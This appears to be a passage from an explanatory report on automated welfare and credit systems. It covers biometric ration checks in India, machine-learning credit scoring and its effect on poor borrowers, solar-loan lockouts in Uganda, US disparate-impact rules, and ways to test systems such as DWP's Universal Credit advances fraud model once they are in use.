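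Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, agreed that the first stage had no benefits but maintained that the second did. They argued that the first month is the best guide to the long run, because officials enforced the formula properly only then. In later months the records showed many shops with negative amounts of grain, which is impossible and meant that the state was no longer cutting their supplies as planned. They also noted that, before the formula took effect, dealers in the early areas expected the bribe needed to get a shop licence to fall by 72 per cent. That suggests the dealers expected to steal less in future, although only about a third of them answered the question.

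In their last reply in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) said they had been looking for a *sustained* fall in leakage and still saw no convincing evidence of one. They also complained that the economists had offered no clear solution for people the check shuts out.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. For the people who depend on rations, "pain without gain" is closer to the truth about 2017, because up to half of the cut over the four months came out of their grain and none of the savings went to them. The government did save money for a while. The claim that a fresh start would have worked better is a reasonable forecast, but neither side had data on what happened after the formula returned in 2018.

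### The two programmes compared rule by rule

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*, set the two reforms side by side.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| People who can't pass the check | Paid from a paper list | One-time password by text message |
| Pace | Half of payments after two years, never compulsory | Over 90 per cent of households within six months, compulsory |
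| Official aim | Better service for recipients | Savings for the government |
| Who hands over the benefit | New local agents | The same dealers as before |
| Past shortfalls | No large backlog to recover | Dealers answerable for up to 11 months of missing grain |
| Who gained from lower leakage | Recipients | The government |

The most plausible explanation for the losses from the first stage is whether people who couldn't pass the check had an alternative they could use. In Jharkhand, the losses fell mainly on unlinked households, which couldn't use a password because the machine had nobody to send it to. In Andhra Pradesh, people without a card could still collect their money.

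The pace of a rollout matters for the same reason. Jharkhand made the check compulsory when almost a quarter of households were still unlinked. By October 2016 that share had fallen to about 6 per cent in the early areas, so a delay of even a few months would have protected many families. Like HMRC's child benefit rollout, the programme expanded before its safeguards were ready.

The technology seems to matter less than critics feared. In Jharkhand, losses were no worse where the mobile signal was weak or where machines had to work online. But the state did not assign online and offline machines at random, and Drèze and his co-authors had found that people made more trips in villages with online machines.

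Andhra Pradesh also ranked higher on one index of governance, third of 19 states to Jharkhand's 17th. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that better governance explains the results, since Jharkhand installed its machines faster. But a weak administration may be able to install machines quickly and still be unable to deal with a widow whose fingerprint won't scan.

They think the main cause was political: Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and Jharkhand wanted to save money. This would support the critics who trace harm to the operator's purpose, and it fits the safeguards each state chose. But the trials can't test this explanation, because the two states differed in aim, pace and the alternative to the check all at once, and nobody assigned these differences at random. With only two states, any or all of them could explain the different outcomes.

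The programmes also differed. Andhra Pradesh's paid cash wages and pensions, while Jharkhand's sold grain. In Andhra Pradesh, officials were claiming wages in other people's names, which a fingerprint check can stop. In Jharkhand, at most 3 per cent of ration cards belonged to households that did not exist, and much of the theft was from real customers. The check was therefore a better remedy for the fraud in Andhra Pradesh than for the theft in Jharkhand, whatever the rules around it.

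### When a fingerprint fails

A survey in Krishna, the richest district of Andhra Pradesh, comes closer to holding the programme constant. People in Krishna used Aadhaar to collect rations, as in Jharkhand, but a village official in Krishna could vouch for anyone whose fingerprint failed. Muralidharan and colleagues report that 2 per cent of recipients said they had missed rations because of a technical fault, and that officials resolved these cases quickly. Seventy per cent preferred the new system to the old one. The survey had no comparison group, and any programme is easier to run in a rich district.

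An alternative to the fingerprint check also lets some fraud through, but in Jharkhand the benefit would have outweighed the harm. Of every 100 ration cards, about 23 were unlinked and at most 3 were fake, so using paper records to serve every unlinked card would have protected at least 20 real households while supplying at most 3 fake ones.

The greater risk is that a dealer who can skip the fingerprint check can also record sales to real people who never came. This was the main kind of theft under the old paper system, and in Andhra Pradesh leakage did not fall among people paid from the paper list. It therefore matters who can override the machine. A village official who vouches for a customer has less to gain from a false entry than the dealer, who would keep the grain.

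Another option is to ask for fingerprints less often. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that people who always use the same shop could verify their identity online once a year and offline the rest of the time. They also argue that before cancelling a card, the state should send someone to visit the household and confirm that nobody has used the card for at least 12 months. That rule should apply only to linked cards, because a family that failed the check every month would also appear in the records as never having come.

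## Do more accurate credit models help poor borrowers?

More accurate models have the best chance of helping poor people in lending, because a lender has to predict whether someone will repay, while a fingerprint check only has to establish who they are. A lender that can't tell reliable applicants from unreliable ones has to refuse them all or charge the reliable ones more to cover the others' defaults. If it could tell them apart, it could lend to more people and charge many of them less. The evidence supports part of this argument, but more accurate models benefit lenders more than borrowers.

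### How a lender turns a prediction into an offer

Suppose a lender needs to earn 10 per cent a year on each loan to cover its costs, and recovers nothing when a borrower defaults. If p is the predicted chance of default and r is the interest rate, the lender breaks even when:

(1 − p) × (1 + r) = 1.10

An applicant with a 5 per cent chance of default has to pay 15.8 per cent interest, and one with a 15 per cent chance has to pay 29.4 per cent. A lender can also use the prediction to set the credit limit. If it accepts an expected loss of £50 per customer, it can lend £1,000 to the first applicant and £333 to the second.

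Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, use a fuller version for US mortgages. In simplified form, the lender's expected profit on a loan is:

profit = α + βR − γδ − c

Here α is income from fees, βR is the interest the lender keeps, δ is the chance of default, γ is what the lender loses in a default, and c is other costs. The lender approves applicants whose estimated risk is low enough to make the loan worthwhile for the lender. The formula does not include the borrower's welfare. The lender earns as much from a family that repays by skipping meals as from one that repays easily, and a default counts as a loss even if the loan kept the borrower in work.

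A small example shows what greater accuracy does. The lender charges at most 35 per cent, which rules out anyone with a predicted chance of default above about 18.5 per cent. Its old model sorts 200 applicants into two groups of 100, and a better model divides each group further:

| Default chance, old model | Default chance, new model | Applicants | Poor applicants | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
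| 10% | 5% | 60 | 10 | 22.2% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 15% | 20 | 15 | 22.2% | 29.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 15 | 22.2% | Refused |
| 20% | 10% | 50 | 35 | Refused | 22.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 50 | 35 | Refused | Refused |

The lender now makes 130 loans instead of 100, and expects 8.5 per cent of them to fail instead of 10 per cent. The number of poor borrowers rises from 40 to 60. But of the 40 poor people who could borrow before, 15 now get no loan and another 15 pay £72 a year more on a £1,000 loan. The weighted measure of harm would count that £72 more heavily than the same sum taken from a richer household. The model doesn't predict what the 15 people refused loans would have done with the money or how much a default would have harmed them, and whether refusal hurts them depends on both.

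### Who gains from machine learning

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional statistics and again with machine learning, then checked which borrowers' predicted risk was lower with machine learning. VoxEU's *The effect of machine learning on credit markets*, the researchers' summary of an early draft, describes data on about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. Predicted risk fell for about 65 per cent of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50 per cent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

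None of the models used race as an input, but a flexible model might still infer a borrower's race from other facts. To test for this, the researchers added race to the simple model, then replaced the simple model with the flexible one. Adding race produced less than 10 per cent of the total improvement in accuracy. Most of the improvement came from combinations of permitted facts, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, which predict default in ways the simple model did not capture.

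The researchers then estimated how lenders would use the new predictions. In their estimates, machine learning made interest rates more unequal between racial groups, but more people in disadvantaged groups could get a mortgage. This matches the example above, in which more poor people can borrow and some of them pay more. However, the study uses a hypothetical lender and compares racial groups, so it shows how a more accurate model can help some people and harm others but doesn't measure the effect on the poor.

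Albanesi and Vamossy's *Credit Scores* (2024) is more optimistic. It compares a widely used US credit score with their own machine-learning model and finds that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and it raised these groups' standing. Who gains from a new model depends partly on which mistakes the old one made, and the two studies started from different models. Fuster and colleagues started from a simple statistical model of mortgage default, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy started from a commercial score and studied consumer debt in general.

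### Why a better model can't fill an empty file

A credit score summarises a person's past borrowing, so there is little data behind the score of someone who has borrowed little. Blattner and Nelson measured how much this affects the score's accuracy, using credit records from a sample of 50 million Americans. They judged the score by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaults. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. Among mortgage applicants, it was 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

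It is hard to check a credit score's mistakes on applicants whom lenders refuse, because they have no mortgage to default on. The researchers therefore looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a reasonable substitute, but it leaves out people with no other debts, who probably have some of the thinnest credit files.

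An inaccurate score hurts reliable applicants because a sensible lender gives it less weight. In a version of Blattner and Nelson's model with a single score, the lender's estimate of an applicant is:

estimate = w × applicant's score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w rises with the precision of the score. Suppose the average is 600, the lender requires an estimate of 660, and two applicants both score 700. The first has a long credit history, so w is 0.8, the estimate is 680 and the lender approves the loan. The second has a thin file, so w is 0.4, the estimate is 640 and the lender refuses, even though both applicants may be equally good at paying their bills.

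Blattner and Nelson found that two changes to how credit models are trained did little to narrow the gap, whether they used simple statistics or machine learning. The model might have caused the gap, because US law forbids lenders to build separate models for different races and poorer applicants are a minority in the training data. To test this, they built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts about each. They trained separate models for each group, and then tried giving the groups equal weight, a correction similar to the one Amsterdam used.

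A better-fitted model cannot make up for information missing from a borrower's credit file. Suppose two tenants have identical files, each showing one credit card held for a year. One has paid the rent on time for ten years and the other has often paid late, but neither landlord reports to a credit bureau. Any model that uses only these files must give both tenants the same score.

Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. The score was also less reliable for people who had defaulted before or had few types of loan. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict because low incomes are less stable and past payments don't show who will lose their job next year. Adding data on payday loans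 did not help.

These results are partly compatible with Albanesi and Vamossy's, because a new model can be more accurate for poor people than an older one and still be less accurate for them than for the rich. But the two studies disagree about how much accuracy can improve, since Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models performed about as well as the commercial score they studied.

New kinds of data look more promising. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* combined credit bureau records with bank account data, which can show whether someone has money left at the end of the month. It tested the models against how people repaid accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The most accurate model in every subgroup used machine learning and both kinds of data, and it approved the most people in most subgroups at most levels of risk. Machine learning with bureau data alone generally came second,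 so FinRegLab found some benefit from machine learning itself as well. But a poor applicant might reasonably hesitate to share bank records, and someone paid in cash has less to show in them.

A lender can also create the missing data by lending. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays. Otherwise, an applicant who is refused may return a year later with the same thin file and be refused again. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, making the scores equally precise for all groups roughly halved the differences in mortgage approval.

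Lenders using a perfectly accurate credit model would still charge many poor people more, because people with little money to spare miss more payments. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census data and found that by age 25 there were large gaps in scores by race, class and hometown. Missed payments in early adulthood were the main cause. An earlier version of the study (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), covering over 25 million people, connects lower scores with higher interest rates and lower credit limits.

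### What borrowers gain from a loan

None of these studies measured whether loans help borrowers. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the company enrolled 46,937 new applicants in an experiment. It approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual score cut-off to the rest.

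The average first loan was about 5,600 naira ($15), due after 28 days at 15 to 22 per cent interest a month, so the borrower owed between 6,440 and 6,832 naira. The company let borrowers who repaid gradually borrow more and did not lend again to those who defaulted. At 15 per cent a month, interest covers a lender's losses until 13 per cent of its loans default, assuming it recovers nothing from defaulters and leaving out its running costs.

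After about three months, automatic approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain came from less depression. The researchers ruled out large increases or decreases in income, spending or the ability to cope with shocks. Of those surveyed, 94 per cent did not regret borrowing.

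This is direct evidence about people whom a lender relying on a score would have refused. The gains seemed largest among those with low scores and those without work, although these differences were not statistically significant. The score ranked applicants by how likely they were to repay, which is a poor guide to how much a loan would help them. A lender with a more accurate score would have refused many of the same people, and been more confident in doing so.

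The results are less informative about the very poor or the long run. Only 1,618 of the applicants (3.4 per cent) completed the survey and entered the main analysis. Applicants needed a smartphone and a bank account, three quarters of those surveyed were men, and most had a job or a business. Twenty-three per cent of borrowers defaulted at least once, and three months is too short to show how losing access to the lender affected them.

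Björkegren and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that compared applicants just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the loan. In Kenya, digital loans had small but generally positive effects, mainly helping households cope with shocks. In Malawi, there was some evidence that borrowers felt better off financially, and telling people more about the high fees and the risks of default increased demand. Neither result fits the view that such loans usually trap people who don't understand them, but both studies covered people near the cut-off, not the riskiest applicants.

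### Solar power as security for school fees

A lender can also take more risk if it can put pressure on the borrower to repay. In Uganda, Fenix International sells solar power systems on credit and can switch them off remotely when payments stop. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) studied a second loan, in cash for school fees, that Fenix offered to customers who had finished paying for their systems. Families put up those systems as security.

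The family paid a deposit of 50,000 shillings and received 300,000, so it borrowed a net 250,000. It owed 300,000 in 100 daily payments of 3,000, each less than a dollar. If it paid every day, the annual rate was 119 per cent. Slower payers faced a lower rate because Fenix added no interest until they were well behind, but they lost their light on the days they did not pay for.

The researchers invited 27,081 eligible customers and randomly divided the 3,300 who were interested into four groups. The control group received no offer. The second group could borrow with the solar system as security, and the third could borrow without the lock. The fourth accepted a loan with the lock and then learned that Fenix would not use it.

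| | Loan without lock | Loan with lock |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 51% | 44% |
| Repaid in full within 200 days | 47% | 66% |
| Lender's monthly return | −6.9% | −3.7% |

The surprise group had agreed to the lock but did not face it. Its members were the same kind of borrower as those who did face it, so any difference in repayment between the two groups came from how the lock changed people's behaviour. That accounted for about two thirds of the rise in repayment. The rest came from people who expected to miss payments and turned the loan down. The lock raised the lender's annual return by 38 percentage points in this version of the study and by 49 in the published one, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024).

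For a family with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised enrolment from 88 to 91 per cent and spending on each child's schooling by 26 per cent. Only about half of the families took the loan, so the effect on borrowers was roughly twice as large, about 6 percentage points for enrolment. Asset sales did not increase significantly, and families did not run short of money for food or medical treatment more often. This is the strongest evidence that a lock can help poor people, because it comes from a randomised trial that measured outcomes for children as well as for the lender.

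But enrolment rose by about the same amount in all three groups that could borrow, so the gain came from the loans rather than the lock. Spending per child rose most in the group with the lock, by 38 per cent, but the difference from the group without it was not statistically significant. The lock helped by making lenders more willing to lend. Gertler and colleagues argue that loans with the lock should be compared with no loan, since no company would keep offering unsecured loans that lost so much. Jack and Smith made a similar argument for prepaid electricity, but the Ugandan trial had a control group to test it.

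Even with the lock, the loans in the trial lost money. Fenix had accepted riskier customers than usual and lent them more. Its earlier loans, which used the lock and stricter screening, had earned 5.1 per cent a month. A commercial lender would therefore probably refuse some of the families in the trial, so the trial doesn't show that commercial lending would help them. The participants were also better placed than many rural Ugandans, since they had already paid off a solar system and more of them worked outside farming.

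### How the lock compares with a prepaid meter

Both devices automatically switch off a household's power when money runs out and restore it after a payment. The Ugandan families went without power more often than most prepaid customers do. The median household with the lock lost its solar power on 50 of the first 200 days. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes a borrower, Harima, who felt embarrassed and ashamed on her nights in the dark. She had understood the terms of her solar loan, and her provider could give her only a few extra days.

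In return for that risk, the Ugandan families got cash they could not easily have borrowed elsewhere. The Cape Town households that switched to prepaid meters got no loan, and they could no longer borrow by paying their bills late. Fenix customers could also decline the loan, and those who valued their electricity most were less likely to accept the lock. Many Australian households on prepaid meters have no choice about using them.

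The danger also differs, because a small solar system provides only a modest amount of electricity. A family that loses it may spend the evening without light, whereas a family whose prepaid meter cuts off the air conditioning at 42 °C may be in danger by the afternoon. Counting days without power would make the Ugandan lock look worse, although each of those days probably did less harm.

Cutting off a prepaid meter is in one respect easier to justify than locking a solar system, because it saves the utility the cost of the electricity. When Fenix locks a solar system that could have kept running at almost no cost, the family loses its light and nobody else gets it. The lock's only purpose is to make people pay. Gertler and colleagues show in their model that a moderately strict lock can therefore leave people better off than a very strict one. A stricter lock makes more people repay, but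 those who can't repay lose more of the device's value.

This matters more as lenders lock other things. PayJoy, an American company, secures loans on smartphones in Mexico and elsewhere, and over two million US cars have a device that lets a lender stop them from starting. A borrower who can't drive to work may find it harder to pay. Ford has applied for a patent on a system that could switch off only the air conditioning, stereo or cruise control, so the borrower could still drive. The Ugandan trial does not show that locking a phone or a car harms borrowers as little as locking a lamp does.

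### Lending rules in the United States

US regulators have mostly been concerned with discrimination in lending. A practice has a *disparate impact* if it disadvantages a protected group, such as Black applicants, even though the same rule applies to everyone and nobody intended to discriminate. Disparate impact is closely related to distributive harm, but the law covers race, sex and similar characteristics instead of income.

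In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement. The state alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It also objected to Earnest's "knockout rules" (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). These rules reject an applicant over a single fact, regardless of the rest of the application, so a more accurate model would not help the people they reject. Earnest must now maintain a detailed system for governing its models (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

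The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published a rule stating that the Act does not allow claims of disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the CFPB had never taken this position and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The rule took effect on 21 July. The CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

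Supporters argue that the old approach to fair lending enforcement went beyond what Congress wrote. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) criticizes broad theories of unintended bias with no demonstrated cause. Lenders can also argue that fear of bias claims may keep useful data out of their models. Blattner and Nelson report that credit scores leave out income partly because of concerns about disparate impact. If more data helps people with thin credit files, a rule that discourages lenders from using it could hurt the people it is meant to protect.

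The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues against the change and says the rule practically ends for-profit lenders' ability to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues also gives opponents a strong argument. Its models did not use race and complied with the law at the time, and most of their unequal effects did not come from inferring a borrower's race. An investigator looking only for intentional discrimination would find none, but one looking at results could ask whether another model was as accurate and less unequal. FinRegLab's comparison suggests that lenders can sometimes find such a model.

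Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon these checks after the change, because disparate impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading.

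Language models will make some of these questions harder. A lender could use one to read bank statements or an applicant's explanation of a missed payment, which might help someone with little credit history. But the lender would still have to test whether the details the model picks out predict repayment, and small differences in how people write could affect the result. US lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its decision.

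The dispute over disparate impact is not mainly about poverty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating against people for receiving public assistance, but not for having a low income. Even under the old rule, a lender that used an accurate model and charged poor applicants more did not break the Act on that ground alone.

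## Which tests during operation would have shown the harm?

*Deployment-time evaluation* means measuring what a system does to people while it is in real use. Investigators do this when they check a lender's model for disparate impact on real applicants, and benefits agencies and utilities can do the same with their own systems. A prepaid meter can pass every laboratory test, so only records from people's homes can show how long families go without power. Six kinds of test could have uncovered most of the harm in the cases so far, though each can miss some harm.

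| Test | Harm it would have shown | Harm it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with the staff and rules of the full rollout | Extra child benefit suspensions after HMRC dropped the early payroll check | Jharkhand's cut in grain supplies, which grew with months of recorded stock |
| Staggered rollout with a comparison group | Extra hours without power on prepaid meters | Universal Credit's early payday, if officials compared only average awards |
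| Random referrals beside the model's | Smart Check's failure to pick cases much better than caseworkers | Prepaid cut-offs, which involve no choice of whom to check |
| Results by income and place | Child benefit errors in Northern Ireland, and water shortages on crowded plots in Phiri | Harm that falls evenly on every group |
| Length of wrongful stops | Long waits for child benefit | Dutch parents whom officials still wrongly regarded as frauds |
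| Pooled complaints | The early payday | Ration-card holders with nobody to complain to |

### Pilots that match the rollout

A pilot predicts the results of a rollout only if the operator runs both the same way, with the same letters, data, deadlines and grade of staff. The National Audit Office reports that during HMRC's child benefit pilot, officials first invited claimants to telephone interviews, then dropped that step because few people took part. The rollout differed from the pilot in its staff, its letter and the period it searched.

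HMRC could have randomly assigned the first 500 cases to the new process or the old one and compared the results. In the pilot, it suspended payments to eligible people in 34 per cent of matches, and in the rollout in about 60 per cent. With 250 cases in each group, a gap that large would be about six times the typical size of a chance difference (the standard error). HMRC opened 650 enquiries in the first two weeks, so it would soon have had enough cases, although it would have had to wait for decisions on them.

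A small pilot can still miss a rare disaster. If each case has a chance p of going badly wrong, the chance of seeing no disaster in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the *rule of three*:

highest plausible p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A pilot of 300 people with no disasters is compatible with a disaster rate of one in 100. In a programme the size of HMRC's first rollout, that rate would mean disaster for nearly 240 families.

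A test's length and season also matter. Jharkhand's formula did the most damage where shops had used the machines longest, so it would have looked harmless in a two-month pilot with new machines. A utility would learn little about cut-offs in a heatwave from a trial of prepaid meters in mild weather.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can still apply these lessons. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one DWP machine-learning model in use and four more in development and testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making every decision. The test results will be a good guide to a rollout only if the reviewers have the same training and workload as the staff who will do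 the job later.

### Staggered rollouts and what averages hide

An operator that can't switch everyone at once can draw lots for the order, as Cape Town and Jharkhand did, and use the areas still waiting as a comparison. The main technical difficulty is that neighbours resemble each other. A hot week or a bad shop affects everyone nearby, so 100 customers in one area provide less information than 100 scattered across a city. The usual correction is:

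effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number in each area, and ρ measures how alike neighbours are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). Cape Town had 4,246 customers in 27 areas, or about 157 in each. With a ρ of only 0.02, an illustrative figure, they would provide about as much information as 1,030 independent customers. Adding areas therefore improves precision much more than adding customers to the existing ones.

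Evaluators also have to decide in advance which groups to examine separately. In Jharkhand, the 23 per cent of households without a linked Aadhaar number lost 49 rupees a month. Averaged over all households, that is 11 rupees, well within the study's margin of error of 24 rupees. Comparing averages was therefore unlikely to reveal the harm, even with a carefully run lottery. The researchers found it because they examined unlinked households separately and counted how many households received nothing.

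The early payday would have been even harder to see in an average. It cost someone with Danielle Johnson's pay and assessment dates about £484 a year but affected under 1 per cent of working claimants, so the average loss across all working claimants would have been less than £5 a year.

Staggering a rollout lets fraud or unpaid bills continue in the areas that wait. It also works as a test only while some areas are still waiting, so it could not measure the effects of Jharkhand's supply formula, which began everywhere at once.

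### Random referrals and the Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. A machine-learning model estimates the chance that each request is fraudulent, and an employee reviews the requests it rates as high risk. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes two features that make the model easier to evaluate than most.

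Along with the requests that the model flags, DWP sends reviewers a random sample of those it rated as low risk. Without this sample, DWP would learn nothing about the frauds the model misses, because nobody would review them. It also couldn't tell whether reviewers reject flagged requests because the requests are fraudulent or because the reviewers reject much of what they see. Reviewers can't simply agree with the model, because DWP doesn't show them the score or tell them that the model sent the case.

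Reviewers found fraud 2.9 times as often in the flagged requests as in the random sample. DWP's description of that sample is hard to square with the result. It combines random low-risk and random high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Suppose this means half of each, and call the share of fraud h among high-risk requests and l among low-risk ones. The ratio would then be:

h ÷ ((h + l) ÷ 2) = 2h ÷ (h + l)

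Apart from chance variation, that ratio can't exceed 2, even if no low-risk request is fraudulent. DWP presumably either weights the two halves or samples both groups at the same rate. Either way, 2.9 would measure the model against checking people at random.

How many honest people the model flags depends on how common fraud is, as well as on the ratio. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5 per cent. If 7.5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, 22 per cent of the flags would be right (2.9 × 7.5) and 78 per cent wrong. If 1 per cent were fraudulent, 97 per cent would be wrong. These figures are rough, because the share of money lost may differ from the share of requests that are fraudulent, and because they leave out fraud that other checks stop before payment.

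Schofield (2025), the DWP's most senior official, told Parliament in a letter (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. If 22 per cent of flags were right throughout, staff would have reviewed about 32,000 requests to find those 7,000, and about 25,000 would have come from honest claimants.

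Schofield also writes that DWP can't give a precise rate of fraud in advances because it has no formal programme of random enquiries. But the control referrals are a random sample, and DWP already uses them to calculate the 2.9 figure. If DWP published the number of control referrals and their results, outsiders could estimate both the rate of fraud and the share of wrong flags, although a quick review may find less fraud than a full enquiry would.

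The best argument for the model is that the earlier process was worse for most people. DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms. Most requests now go through without an appointment. The £5 million doesn't include the value of that convenience. But other checks also contributed to that sum, and *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

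### Who the advances model flags

The fairness assessment compares groups in two ways. One ratio shows how often the model flags a group relative to a comparison group. The other shows how often reviewers reject the requests it flagged, which DWP counts as correct referrals. Multiplying the first ratio by the relative share of wrong flags gives a third measure, the number of wrong flags per applicant:

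wrong flags = referral ratio × (1 − c₁) ÷ (1 − c₀)

Here c₁ is the share of referrals in the group that are correct, and c₀ is the same share in the comparison group. DWP does not publish either figure, so the last column below uses an assumed c₀ of 20 per cent.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Correct when flagged | Wrong flags per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
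| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely as the comparison group to have their requests flagged, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The finding for people aged 55 to 65 matters more. The model flagged them almost three times as often as the comparison group, and those flags were much less likely to be right.

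Flags against non-UK nationals were about as reliable as flags against UK nationals, so the model was fair by that measure. But an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest UK national. Amsterdam had to choose between the same two measures of fairness.

DWP's test checks whether the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1, but ignores their size. If the model flags a group more often and those flags are also right more often, or less often on both counts, DWP regards that as a sign of a good outcome. Couples pass because both their ratios are below 1, even though the model flags them nearly as often as single people and those flags are only a quarter as likely to be right.

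DWP could test only age out of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act. It requires at least 70 per cent of claimants to have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those with flagged requests had done so. DWP has reason to be cautious, because if 60 per cent of people answer and half of those are women, the true share of women could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. But it could narrow the range by phoning a random sample of those who left the questions blank. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

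DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. It relied heavily on its safeguards. An employee makes every decision, people who are turned down can ask again, and half of the flagged requests that staff approved were paid within a day.

The one-day figure is a median, so it would be the same even if a tenth of honest applicants waited three weeks. It also leaves out honest applicants whom reviewers refused. DWP could address both problems by publishing the longest waits and checking a sample of refusals.

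The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, also accepted the safeguards. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that confidential information from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't prevent unequal results, as the mortgage studies found for race. Non-UK nationals were still 2.27 times as likely to have a request flagged.

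The July 2025 fairness assessment appears to be the latest. IMA cited no newer one when it closed its inquiry in August 2026. A month later, Parliament published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. Effectiveness is separate from fairness, since a retrained model could catch more fraud and still flag non-UK nationals just as often.

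### When human reviewers correct a system

DWP calls the employee's decision its "ultimate safeguard". Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that such assurances usually lack evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He adds that promising human review makes a faulty system easier to adopt and shifts blame to front-line staff. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use the algorithm.

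Some evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault once caused a model that scores reports of child neglect to display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they didn't know about the fault. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that staff there also reduced the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports investigated. The gap would have been 20 percentage points if the model alone had been followed, but it was 9 under the staff's decisions.

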